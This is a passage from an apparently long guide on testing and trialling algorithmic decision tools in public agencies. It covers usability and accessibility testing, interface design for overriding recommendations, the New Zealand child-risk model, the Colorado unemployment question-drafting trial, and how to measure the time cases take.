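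The number of problems a test finds also depends on who happens to take part. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) describes a test with 60 people, from which the researcher drew random groups. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%.

An agency can estimate its own p once a few sessions are over. On the formula's assumptions, two testers together find (2 − p) times as many different problems as one, so:

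p = 2 − (average number found by a pair ÷ average number found by one tester)

If testers find 12 problems each and pairs find 21 between them, the two testers in a pair have 3 problems in common, a quarter of what each found. This implies that one tester finds a quarter of all the problems, so the interface has about 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48. Nielsen and Landauer found such estimates very unstable with two or three testers and reasonably stable with about six or more.

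Finding most of an interface's problems is not enough if the ones missed are dangerous. Suppose a screen hides a warning whenever the claimant has a legal guardian, which is true of 2% of claims. A tester who works through ten ordinary claims has an 18% chance of getting at least one of these. If half the testers who get one make a mistake, the chance that any one tester reveals the fault (p) is 0.09, and the agency needs 32 testers for a 95% chance of finding it. If the agency instead puts a guardianship case in every session, p rises to 0.5 and five testers give a 97% chance.

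Researchers can also use seeded errors to test how staff handle the algorithm's own mistakes. If one summary in a hundred omits a decisive fact, few testers will see such a summary by chance, so the researcher plants one in each session. These sessions test whether the screen allows an officer to find and correct the mistake. How often staff catch errors in normal work is measured later, in the trial.

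### Staff who use assistive technology

Some officers use a screen reader, which turns text into speech or braille. Others magnify the screen, or work by keyboard or voice alone. If one officer in twenty uses a screen reader, a random group of five testers has only a 23% chance of including one. The agency has to recruit these officers deliberately and let them test with their own equipment and settings.

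A specialist should first check the interface against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. Automatic checkers are good at finding unlabelled buttons and faint text, but they can't show whether a task still makes sense to someone using a screen reader.

Decision tools have some accessibility problems of their own. Screen readers cannot read out a red, amber or green rating unless it is also provided as text. They may not announce a recommendation that loads a few seconds after the rest of the page. Someone using a magnifier may see the recommendation but miss the warning at the far edge of the screen.

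Scanned documents are a more serious problem because a screen reader can't read a picture of a page. A blind officer may be able to hear the algorithm's summary but not the medical report it came from. She is then formally the human in the loop but can't check the summary against the report. The agency should look at results from screen reader users separately, because the only one in the test may have failed even if 95% of testers passed.

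### A final test with pass marks

After fixing the problems it found, the agency freezes the design and tests it with new people, who work without help and without talking. It writes the tasks and pass marks beforehand so that nobody can lower them after a poor result. For an invented benefits tool tested with 20 officers, the tasks and pass marks might look like this.

| Task | What counts as success | Pass mark |
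|---|---|---|
| Find the recommendation | States it correctly within 30 seconds | 18 of 20 |
| Check one statement in the summary | Opens the right page of the file | 19 of 20 |
| Reject a wrong recommendation | Saves the right decision | 20 of 20 |
| Undo an accidental acceptance | Reopens the case before the letter goes out | 20 of 20 |

The pass marks are strictest where a failure would harm a claimant, but even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If one officer in seven couldn't work out how to reject a recommendation, 20 randomly chosen officers would still all succeed about 5% of the time. In a department with 700 officers, one in seven would be 100 people who can't overrule the software, so the agency needs to keep watching for failed overrides after the test.

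Testers often finish by filling in the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire that John Brooke published in 1996. They rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, for instance that the system is easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable.

score = 2.5 × [sum of (each odd answer − 1) + sum of (5 − each even answer)]

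The score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a percentage. A tester who gives every favourable statement a 4 and every unfavourable one a 2 scores 2.5 × (15 + 15) = 75. A tester who gives every statement a 5 scores 50, so alternating favourable and unfavourable statements limits the effect of careless agreement. A common rule of thumb puts the average product at about 68. *PeerCoPilot* used only four questions modelled on the scale, all favourable, so its results can't be compared with that benchmark.

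The scale is quick to use and good for comparing two versions of a screen. It can't show which part of a screen caused trouble, whether officers understood the recommendation or whether they decided correctly. Staff may also like a tool that doesn't improve their work, as happened in a trial described in the next section. A design that lets officers accept everything with one click could easily score higher than one that makes them stop and think.

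### When the recommendation appears

An interface can pass all these tests and still lead officers towards wrong decisions, so the agency should also test the design choices most likely to cause them.

For officers to form their own view before seeing the algorithm's, the screen has to hide the algorithm's output until they have recorded that view. Other parts of the interface can still reveal the output early. A worklist sorted by risk shows roughly what the score is before anyone opens the file, and a draft refusal letter among the documents reveals the likely result. Think-aloud sessions are a good way to find these leaks because officers tend to mention what they notice. The software should also log how long officers take to enter their provisional view, to help testers spot careless first answers.

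The experiments Green cites, in which a risk score led people to give risk more weight, suggest that it matters whether staff see the recommendation or the case file first, but they don't show how much it matters in a particular office. An agency can test this by giving half its testers the recommendation first and the other half the file first, using the same cases and including some wrong recommendations. With ten people in each half, only a very large difference will stand out. If no difference stands out, it would be safer to start the trial with officers judging each case before they see the recommendation, provided they have time to do it properly.

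### How the screen shows uncertainty

The same prediction can appear as "72", "high risk", "about 7 in 10 similar cases" or a range from 60% to 80%. Staff cannot tell from the bare number what it measures. The label hides how close a case is to the boundary. If "high" starts at 70, scores of 69 and 71 get different labels although they mean nearly the same thing. The shift after the doctors' practices changed their urgency labels suggests that such wording matters.

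Researchers can ask testers to explain the display in their own words, which shows whether they have misread the scores. They can then ask what testers would do differently if the displayed range were twice as wide. If testers always answer "nothing", the range takes up space without helping them.

The screen should also show when the software has made no prediction. The triage software that Wilson and colleagues studied made no suggestion when a request contained too little clear information. A busy receptionist could take an empty box to mean that nothing is urgent, so a label such as "Not assessed: too little information" would be much safer. The staff deciding the case also didn't see the reasons for a suggestion, although the developer could reconstruct the reasons for any suggestion afterwards for an audit.

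### Getting back to the source record

Moon and colleagues tested a language model on child welfare notes and found that it often misjudged which ones were relevant. An officer working from such a model's summary therefore needs easy access to the original notes. Ideally, every statement in the summary links to the page it came from, and the page opens beside the summary. If the officer has to log in to a second system and search for the document, she will check it only when she already doubts the summary.

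Links don't help staff find facts that the summary omits. The screen could also list the documents not used in the summary, so that an officer who sees a hospital letter there knows to open it.

Researchers can test whether officers check summaries against the file by planting a summary that contradicts it and logging who opens the file. If the file is one click away and hardly anyone opens it, a better link is unlikely to help, and the cause may be the officers' performance targets.

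### What it costs to disagree

In the doctors' practices, staff could approve all three suggestions with one click, but to disagree they had to choose an alternative in each field they wanted to change. This is a natural design for fast work, but it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool may push staff further towards accepting its recommendations. It recommends which migrants' cases staff should consider next, and for what enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, published in October 2024, reports that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. Privacy International, a campaign group, bases these claims on internal documents it obtained after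 a year of freedom of information requests.

The Home Office's account appears in the *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's information rights regulator. The department said it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It added that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger any action, because staff still have to enter the action in a separate case system. The regulator accepted this description, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold documents, not whether the design influences staff.

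The claim about explanations is probably true, since none of these points contradicts it. The Home Office's last point complicates it, however, because accepting a recommendation also leads to more work. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) alleges that "design nudges" in IPIC, and in a tool for reviewing the GPS tagging of migrants, encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. This may well be true, but unequal paperwork alone doesn't prove it. To test this, the Home Office could give staff the same cases in two versions of the screen, one of which prompts staff for reasons whether they accept or reject the recommendation.

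Any agency can at least time how long staff take to accept the system's recommendation and how long they take to override it, from the first click to the finished case. Suppose an override takes 90 seconds longer, and an officer who handles 200 requests a day ought to override 30 of them. Those overrides add 45 minutes to her day, so she is likely to accept some recommendations she doubts.

Officers' reasons for disagreeing with the algorithm are often the best evidence of what is wrong with it, so it would be a mistake to stop asking for them. An agency could ask for a short reason whether officers agree or disagree, though they may soon start pasting in the same sentence. It might do better to let officers record a disagreement with one click and explain it later in the day, and to ask for reasons on a random sample of acceptances.

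### Reporting who used the tool and how

Medicine has a useful model for writing up these tests, a checklist called DECIDE-AI. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and present it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It covers the first small studies in which an AI system's advice affects real patients, and has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that would suit almost any study.

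The guideline treats the staff who use a system as participants in the study, alongside the patients, because the staff's experience can change the results. Researchers should report how they recruited the staff, what training they gave them and what the output looked like, preferably with a picture. They should also state when in their work staff saw the output and who made the final decision. Without these details, a report that 19 of 20 officers rejected a wrong recommendation is hard to interpret, because the officers might have had ten minutes of training or three days.

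The checklist's items on use cover how many times people used the system, whether they used it as intended, how often they agreed with it, why they departed from it and when it changed their minds. The last item is easy to report if officers record a provisional view before consulting the system, but nearly impossible otherwise. If the developers alter the system during the study, the researchers should give the date, the reason and any change in results.

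The checklist also covers how users' performance changes with practice. IDEAL Collaboration's *DECIDE-AI*, an introduction to the guideline, points out that clinicians may need time to learn when to trust a system, and that their results with it will fluctuate until they do. An agency should therefore repeat some of its set tasks after officers have used the tool for several weeks, because by then they may have learned where to find the record or stopped opening it.

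Vasey and colleagues left trust out of the checklist because there is no accepted way to measure it, and they made a comparison group optional. They caution that a study can report every item and still be a poor study. They add that even thorough tests before launch will not reliably reveal every difficulty people have with a system in live use. The agency should keep the same records during the live pilot, when officers have a full day's cases to get through and no researcher beside them.

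## Designing the trial

Once the agency has settled the interface, it can test whether staff make better decisions with the algorithm than without it. By introducing the algorithm to real work in stages, the agency can stop a bad system before it harms anyone.

### Four stages of exposure

The cheapest stage is a replay, the test on old cases that developers usually run anyway. It can cover thousands of files, including rare kinds of case that a short trial would miss, but it is easy to get wrong. The algorithm must be given only what was in the file on the day of the decision, because a letter that arrived later can reveal the outcome. Past decisions may also be wrong. If an office wrongly refused one claim in ten, an algorithm that decided every claim correctly would match only 90% of the office's decisions and appear to be only 90% accurate. Experienced reviewers should therefore decide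 a sample of the files afresh.

Silent running checks the live data feed, so it might have exposed a fault like the one in Michigan's data imports before the system accused anyone. It also shows how many cases the algorithm would flag each week, so the agency can judge whether it has enough staff to respond. Its accuracy figures can be misleading when staff already act on the danger the algorithm predicts. If a social worker moves a child out of a violent home, the predicted harm never happens, and a correct warning is counted as a false alarm.

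In a sandbox trial, several officers can decide the same case with the algorithm's help, which is rarely possible in live work. But they know their decisions won't affect anyone, and they have no queue of claimants and get no replies to their letters.

A live pilot adds those missing pressures and shows what happens after a decision, such as appeals. An agency can limit the harm from the algorithm's errors by starting with decisions it can easily reverse and having a senior officer check every refusal before it goes out. It should record the first officer's decision before that check, or it will also be measuring the senior officer's work.

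Developers usually want to fix problems as they find them, which is sensible early on but can leave an agency unsure which version produced which result. The UK government's *Test and Learn*, a guide updated in May 2026, tells teams to agree their decision criteria before testing, document every change, and keep exploratory testing separate from the later evaluation of whether the policy works. For an algorithm, this means freezing one version before the controlled trial. The guide considers its approach less useful for statutory systems with little room to change course. The advice still seems to apply to benefits software, because the law fixes who qualifies for a payment but rarely how the software drafts a letter.

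### New Zealand's silent study of newborns

Silent running can leave an agency with warnings that nobody acts on. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development faced this problem in 2014, when it wanted to test a model that predicted which children would suffer abuse or neglect. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O’Loughlin, 2022) describes how a University of Auckland team built the model from the records of families on benefits, using 132 variables. The team tested it on past records of 57,986 children, about one in eight of whom had a confirmed case of maltreatment before the age of five. Given one child who was later maltreated and one who was not, the model would rank the maltreated child as riskier about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

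The ministry then proposed a silent run. According to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), officials wanted to score all 60,000 children born in a year and watch for two years to see whether the predictions came true. They briefed a new minister, Anne Tolley, in November 2014. She wrote on the briefing "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" and ordered officials to stop the study. The public learned of the proposal in July 2015, when her note caused an uproar.

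Accounts of her objection differ. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, who interviewed her, report that she thought the ministry would withhold services from children at risk, which it had not intended to do. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive modelling questions and answers*, she was concerned that officials would produce scores in real time and do nothing beyond providing the usual services. Withholding services would have been indefensible, but the ministry's actual plan was to do nothing extra, and the objection to that plan applies to any silent run that predicts serious harm.

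Tim Dare, the ethicist who had reviewed the model for the ministry, replied that the children would have received exactly the same services as if there had been no study. The Children's Commissioner, Russell Wills, thought no ethics committee would accept a plan not to act on high risks. McLean reported in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* that the ministry's own ethics application included a hostile scientific review by Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician.

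Dare is right that the study would have left no child worse off, but it would have given the ministry new knowledge, which can create a duty to act. The strength of that duty depends on how accurate the scores are. As an invented example, suppose the model flagged 3,000 newborns as high risk. If one in three later came to harm, ignoring the list would be very hard to justify. If only one in thirty did, visiting every family would put 2,900 of them under suspicion needlessly. The study was meant to find out which rate was closer to the truth, and an agency that has no idea how accurate its scores are can reasonably keep them to itself. But the ministry had some idea, because the test on past records had gone fairly well, and this weakens Dare's defence.

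A delayed test would have avoided most of the problem. The ministry could have taken children born two years earlier, scored them using only the records that existed at their birth, and looked up what had happened to them since. No official would have held a live warning about a newborn. The test would not have checked the live data feed, but a silent run of a few weeks could have done that.

If an agency needs a longer silent run, it should get ethical approval first and set a level of risk at which an independent reviewer looks at the case. The agency should record the score and the staff's original decision before the reviewer steps in, so that it can still use the case in its results. These steps matter much less when the hidden output is a draft letter.

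In December 2014 the ministry decided to test the model with staff who triage cases. Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* describes a test of whether the model could help social workers decide about children who had already been reported. This use was easier to defend because a social worker was looking at each case anyway. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin conclude that the political reaction nevertheless put an end to the model in New Zealand. They also question whether the ministry had enough staff to follow up all the leads. Any silent run should establish early whether there are enough staff to do so.

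### The baseline

Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), which supplements the UK Treasury's evaluation handbook, asks evaluators to describe exactly what they are comparing the AI with. If the comparison is with business as usual, they should document what that consists of before the AI is introduced.

Past decisions are the easiest baseline to obtain, but other people made them, often in a hurry and with different software. If assisted staff in a trial do better than the past record, the algorithm may not be the reason. Staff who work unaided in the same trial are a much better baseline, because they face the same cases and conditions. An agency should also assess the algorithm's output alone, to find out whether the staff who use it improve on it.

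Random assignment makes the assisted and unassisted groups alike on average. Frontier Economics lists three ways to do it. An agency can randomise who gets the tool, who gets it first, or, if everyone has it, who receives encouragement or training to use it. The last option suits a tool already in service. It measures the effect of the encouragement, which will be small if most staff ignore it.

If random assignment is impossible, the agency can compare changes over time in offices that have the tool and offices that don't:

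effect = change in offices with the tool − change in offices without it

Suppose the error rate falls from 12% to 8% in offices with the tool and from 12% to 10% in offices without it. The tool's estimated effect is a reduction of 2 percentage points rather than 4. This assumes that error rates would have fallen by the same amount in both groups without the tool, which is doubtful if managers gave it first to the offices where staff were most eager to use it.

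### What to randomise

An agency can assign the tool by case, by officer, by week or by office.

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Officers and busy periods affect both groups equally | What officers learn from the tool carries over to cases without it |
| Officer | Officers in the unaided group never use the tool | Differences between officers can hide the tool's effect |
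| Officer's week | Compares officers with themselves | Habits from one week can last into the next |
| Office | Colleagues are less likely to pass on the tool's advice | Needs many offices |

In a crossover trial, each officer works both with and without the tool, in a random order. The reason to do this is that cases decided by one officer tend to resemble each other. A strict officer refuses more claims than a lenient one, whatever the software recommends, so her hundredth case adds less information than the first case of a new officer. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

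design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per officer, and the correlation ρ is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between officers. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would provide the same information.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, collected 788 pieces of work from 8 unemployment adjudicators in Colorado, or about 98 each. Assume a correlation of 0.1 within each adjudicator's work:

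design effect = 1 + 97.5 × 0.1 = 10.75

788 ÷ 10.75 ≈ 73

If four adjudicators had used the tool throughout and the other four had never used it, the trial would have been only as informative as one with about 73 unrelated cases, which is far too few for most purposes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 90%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial needs about 200 unrelated cases in each group.

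Giving the same 8 adjudicators more cases would barely raise the effective sample size, which cannot exceed 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80 however many cases they decide. Spreading the 788 cases over 16 adjudicators would raise it to about 135.

Comparing each adjudicator with herself helps much more, because her strictness affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If the tool helps everyone equally and its effects don't carry over between weeks, the 788 cases are worth slightly more than 788 unrelated ones:

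788 ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 876

However, a crossover design does not make 8 people representative of a department of 700. If the tool helps some adjudicators and hinders others, the trial would need more adjudicators to show how common each effect is.

### How earlier cases change later ones

Officers' use of an algorithm changes with practice, and so may the decisions they make when the algorithm is unavailable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a trial could estimate. Suppose that on a given date, staff who have never used the tool get 80 decisions in 100 right, first-time users get 85, staff who have used it for months get 82, and staff who have just lost it after months of use get 77.

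immediate effect = 85 − 80 = +5

habituation effect = 82 − 85 = −3

global effect = 82 − 80 = +2

skilling effect = 77 − 80 = −3

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. An agency that plans to use the tool every day needs to measure the global effect once habits have settled. A two-day trial would instead find a gain of about 5, which overstates the lasting benefit. The negative skilling effect means staff are becoming less able to decide cases on their own, which matters whenever the software fails.

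The direction of the effects can also help in choosing a remedy. If the tool does harm at first but helps after practice, staff should practise on realistic cases before using it on real ones. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing the recommendation only in cases where it is most likely to help. They recommend interviews to find out why, since staff who accept every recommendation need different training from staff who ignore them all.

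Randomising by case gives a biased estimate of the global effect when habits matter, because officers who have the tool on only some of their cases never form the habits of full use. Wang and Baiocchi work this out for a simple model of automation bias, in which officers agree with the algorithm more and more often, whether or not it is right. In a long trial the estimate is off by:

bias = −(1 − p)(2a − 1)b

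Here p is the share of cases with the tool, a is the algorithm's accuracy, and b is how much full exposure eventually raises agreement. If a tool is right 90% of the time, officers have it on half their cases, and full exposure would raise agreement by 20 percentage points, then agreement rises by only 10 points in the trial. Agreeing with this algorithm is right 90% of the time, compared with 10% for disagreeing, so each extra agreement adds 0.8 correct decisions on average. The trial therefore understates the tool's benefit by 10 × 0.8 = 8 percentage points. If officers learn to ignore the tool, the trial overstates its benefit.

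Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. Some officers always have the tool and some never do. The rest either gain it or lose it partway through the trial, at staggered dates. At each date, the agency can compare officers who differ only in their past use of the tool.

Few public agencies could run this design. Even its simplest version needs 10 officers for five periods, and most groups would then have only one officer, too few for the results to mean much. In simulations of growing automation bias, the design needed at least roughly 175 officers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising by case when habits changed strongly, and about 3,700 when they changed weakly.

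A small agency could run a crossover in blocks of several weeks, then compare the early and late weeks of each block. It could also have staff decide similar sets of cases without the tool before and after the trial. This comparison can't separate the tool's effect from that of growing experience, but it would probably reveal a large change. The agency should also run the algorithm on the unaided cases, without showing staff the output, to learn what the tool would have recommended. Doing this in a live pilot raises the same ethical question as New Zealand's study.

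Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 and found that only 51 looked at how repeated use altered the effect. The count is approximate because an AI tool did most of the searching and one person corrected its entries. Wang and Baiocchi's equations cover a fixed algorithm that recommends one of two decisions. They don't cover language models that draft text, although people can form habits with a drafting tool just as easily.

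### The Colorado unemployment trial

Magesh and colleagues worked with the US Department of Labor and the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which runs the state's unemployment benefits. They began by shadowing adjudicators, and found that fact-finding was one of the most tedious and time-consuming parts of the job. When a claimant and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator writes questions to one or both of them, and the exchange can take weeks. Many adjudicators kept their own spreadsheets of questions to copy and edit. New staff found it hard to learn which questions to ask.

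The team designed a tool around this work. One model reads the claim and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics or types her own instructions, and another model drafts the questions. She can then edit, delete or add questions.

Claims data could not leave the agency's systems, so the researchers needed a model they could run there. They chose Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it, continuing its training on examples of the task. They trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples based on questions by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. The old files contained questions but no instructions to a model, so the researchers used larger language models to write an instruction for each set of questions. They also used one of these models to make the old questions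 clearer and more specific.

The researchers drew 200 past claims from 94,279 in which the worker had quit. They left out any claim that a participant had originally handled. Each claim went to four of the eight adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator had ten claims a week, was randomly assigned to start with or without the tool, and switched every week. One adjudicator was promoted partway through, so the trial produced 788 drafts rather than 800.

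Six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of draft questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. They made 1,598 comparisons, each time judging which draft would be better to send. With this method, the researchers didn't need to define a good questionnaire in advance. But the method measured expert preference, and a questionnaire that experts prefer does not necessarily lead to a correct decision.

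### What the trial found

All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved time.

They were right to doubt it. Mean drafting time fell by 4 seconds, with a p-value of 0.8. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool made no difference at all, so 0.8 is no evidence of an effect. It doesn't prove that the effect is zero either. Working backwards from these two figures, the data fit anything from about half a minute saved to half a minute lost. Adjudicators said that the tool sped up easy claims, but that on complex ones they spent the saved time editing the draft. (The next section covers how to time such work.)

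Adjudicators who followed up on a claim asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it. They followed up on 87% of claims in both cases, so the tool did not lead them to question people unnecessarily.

| Comparison | Pairs | Reviewers' preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with the tool or staff without it | 750 | No clear difference | 0.37 |
| Model alone or the historical draft | 90 | Model 54%, historical 31%, the rest equal | 0.1 |
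| Unaided staff in the trial or the historical draft | 105 | Unaided staff 56%, historical 26% | 0.001 |
| Staff with the tool or the model alone | 202 | Staff with the tool | below 0.001 |

Staff sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely 1% of the time. Magesh and colleagues interpret this as staff neither trusting the model blindly nor ignoring it. The edits improved the drafts, but the amount of editing doesn't show whether staff caught the mistakes that mattered. A later section covers how to measure that.

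### Why the baseline changes the verdict

An agency that had compared the model only with its past work would probably have bought it. Reviewers preferred the model's drafts to the historical ones by 54% to 31%, and the staff were enthusiastic. Magesh and colleagues write that the system "significantly outperformed" the historical baseline, although the p-value was 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the advantage was real, unaided staff in the trial beat the historical drafts by a wider margin, so something other than the tool had improved the work.

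Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The eight adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, since managers helped choose them and they were relatively experienced. The conditions may have been unusually good, with no backlog and all the relevant data on one screen. Or taking part in a study may have made the adjudicators more careful (the Hawthorne effect).

If the participants were unusually skilled, the tool might still help weaker or newer staff. If they had more time, the tool might help during a backlog, or the agency might gain as much by putting the data on one screen for everybody. An agency could partly separate these two explanations by having reviewers compare the participants' unaided drafts from the trial with drafts the participants wrote on similar claims before it. If the two sets were equally good, skill would be the likely cause. Setting a realistic time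 limit for some weeks of the trial would show how much time pressure matters.

Wang and Baiocchi's work suggests another possibility, that adjudicators picked up good questions from the tool and used them in their unaided work. Adjudicators switched every week, so most of their unaided work came after they had used the tool. If they had learned from it, their unaided drafts would have improved too, and the comparison would understate the tool's benefit. Drafts written before an adjudicator had seen the tool would be a cleaner baseline, but there were only about 40 such drafts if half the adjudicators started without it.

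Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, and so would probably improve quality in practice. This conclusion seems too generous, because reviewers also preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the model's. The model may well be useful during a surge of claims handled by new staff, but the trial did not test that.

The team had also originally hoped that better questions would mean fewer rounds of letters. A sandbox trial could not test this either, because no claimant or employer received the questions. Counting the rounds, or the appeals that follow, requires a live pilot.

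### A possible gain in consistency

The most encouraging result in Colorado is that the tool may have narrowed the differences between adjudicators, which matters because a claimant's chances should not depend on who gets the file. Two adjudicators reported that the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when using it, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to their unaided ones. Reviewers rated these two adjudicators' unaided work well below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool.

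Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool helps less experienced staff. This is plausible, since a list of suggested topics should help most where someone tends to overlook them. But the finding rests on two people, and the researchers grouped the adjudicators by what they said about the tool in a survey after using it, which doesn't test the effect of experience. To test it, an agency should recruit new and experienced adjudicators, define the groups before the trial starts, and check whether the gap between them narrows.

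### What the result means for newer models

Llama 3 8B dates from 2024, and agencies can now run far stronger open models on their own systems. In Colorado, editing the model's questions used up the time saved on complex claims. A stronger model might write questions that need less editing, so the Colorado result is weak evidence against a tool built today.

It is not evidence for one either. Even if a vendor's newer model writes better drafts, that may not be enough, because staff still have to read the claim and check each question against it. Colorado's adjudicators could already write good questions when they had time.

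The agency could test a newer model cheaply by running it on the same 200 claims and having reviewers compare its drafts, blind, with the unaided drafts the agency already has. If reviewers prefer the unaided drafts, the agency can skip a second trial. It still needs one if they prefer the model's drafts, because only a trial can show whether adjudicators do better work with the new model than without it.

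## Measuring the time a case takes

A tool can speed up one task without saving staff time on the whole case, and it can save staff time without shortening the applicant's wait. An agency therefore needs three measures of time. Task time covers a single step, such as summarising an interview. Staff time covers every minute that anyone at the agency spends on the case, including checking and correcting the algorithm's output and redoing the case if the first decision was wrong. The applicant's wait runs from the day she applies to the day she gets a decision, including the weeks when nobody works on her case.

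Task time tends to produce the most impressive figures. FedScoop's *AI can help government work better*, an article by the head of the research company Mathematica, describes software in King County, Washington, that removes personal information from older residents' applications for property tax exemptions. Officials estimate that it cut the time per application from 30 minutes to less than five seconds. A person can't check an application that quickly, so either the figure excludes checking or no one checks the software's work. If a clerk spent six minutes looking for details the software had missed, the county would still save about 24 minutes per application, which is the figure it needs for planning.

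The time saved in a pilot can depend on which work is timed. Somerset Council tried Magic Notes, which turns recorded meetings into case notes and reports, with 20 staff in children's social care. The staff submitted assessments and reports 65% faster, but their weekly admin time fell by 46%. Both figures may be right, since admin includes work the tool doesn't help with. The fall in admin time is the better guide to how many staff the council needs.

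### Logs, observation and self-report

Software can log when an officer opens a file, edits a draft and saves a decision. Logs are cheap and cover every case, but they count a lunch break as work if the file stays open, and they miss phone calls and handwritten notes. An observer with a stopwatch can time the phone calls, but observation is expensive, and people may work more carefully when watched. Staff can also record their own times, which covers work that nobody else sees, but they forget to record some times and round others, and they may overestimate the time saved by a tool they like. In Colorado, half the adjudicators thought the tool saved time, although average drafting time barely changed.

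Measuring the time a case takes usually requires more than one method, as a study of the AI tool Magic Notes at three English councils shows. Rob Procter of the Alan Turing Institute analysed data about more than 900 recordings, according to Social Care Today's *AI is allowing social workers to escape from behind the desk* (2025). Such data can show how long a conversation lasted, but probably not how long a social worker then spent correcting the notes in another program. The researchers also interviewed 11 staff. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that several described saving a lot of time, but that corrections could take a long time, partly because the tool was slow to process them. Beam, which makes Magic Notes, commissioned the study.

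A sensible combination is to log every case, observe a few dozen to find out what the logs miss, and ask staff to note their off-screen work on the day they do it. The agency must use the same methods for assisted and unaided cases, or it may end up comparing a logged time with a remembered one.

### Three ways to get the same average

In a hypothetical office, cases average 40 minutes without the tool and 28 minutes with it. The 12-minute saving could have several explanations.

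For example, every case might take 40 minutes without the software, while with it nine cases in ten take 20 minutes and the tenth takes 100. The average falls to 28 minutes, but one applicant in ten has a case that takes an hour longer than before, possibly because the software garbled a complicated history and the officer had to correct it. The agency should report the median and the slowest tenth of cases alongside the average, then read the files for some of the slow cases.

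An apparent time saving may come from an easier mix of cases rather than from the tool. If easy cases take 20 minutes and hard ones 60, with or without the tool, an even mix averages 40 minutes and a mix with 80% easy cases averages 28. Random assignment makes such an imbalance unlikely in a large trial. Without it, the agency should compare times for easy and hard cases separately. It should do the same after deployment if the software starts clearing easy cases and leaves the hard ones to staff.

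The average might also hide a trend. If staff decide the same number of cases each week and the weekly average falls steadily from 42 minutes in the first week to 14 in the eighth, the overall average is also 28 minutes. Staff may have learned to use the tool well, or they may have stopped checking it. The agency cannot tell which from the times alone, so it should plot them by week next to the share of planted errors that staff catch.

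### Counting the cases that come back

A fast decision saves little if somebody has to make it again. The net saving per case is:

net saving = (unaided minutes − assisted minutes) − extra share of cases reopened × minutes to redo one

The assisted minutes include checking and correcting the output. The extra share is the percentage of assisted cases that staff reopen minus the percentage of unaided cases that they reopen. If the tool cuts a case from 40 minutes to 28, but staff reopen an extra 8% of cases and need 90 minutes to redo each one:

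net saving = (40 − 28) − 0.08 × 90 = 12 − 7.2 = 4.8 minutes

More than half the saving has gone. If the extra share rose above about 13%, the tool would cost staff time.

A small trial cannot measure this share precisely. If staff reopen 8 of 100 assisted cases and would have reopened none without the tool, the long-run rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. The net result could then range from a saving of about 8 minutes to a loss of 1.5 minutes. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* reports that the institute, a British research body, recommends that studies of AI and productivity give ranges instead of single headline numbers.

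Reopened cases also take time to appear. People accused through Michigan's MiDAS system had 30 days to appeal, so a trial that stopped timing cases on the day of the decision would have missed later appeals. An agency should follow each case at least until the appeal deadline has passed, and longer if appeals take months to resolve.

### The Home Office's asylum pilots

Britain's Home Office tested two AI tools between May and December 2024 with staff who decide asylum claims. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's policy information on the countries applicants come from. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), staff with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a 32% saving, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.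 Staff with the search tool spent 37 minutes less per case on research, 12 of them before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

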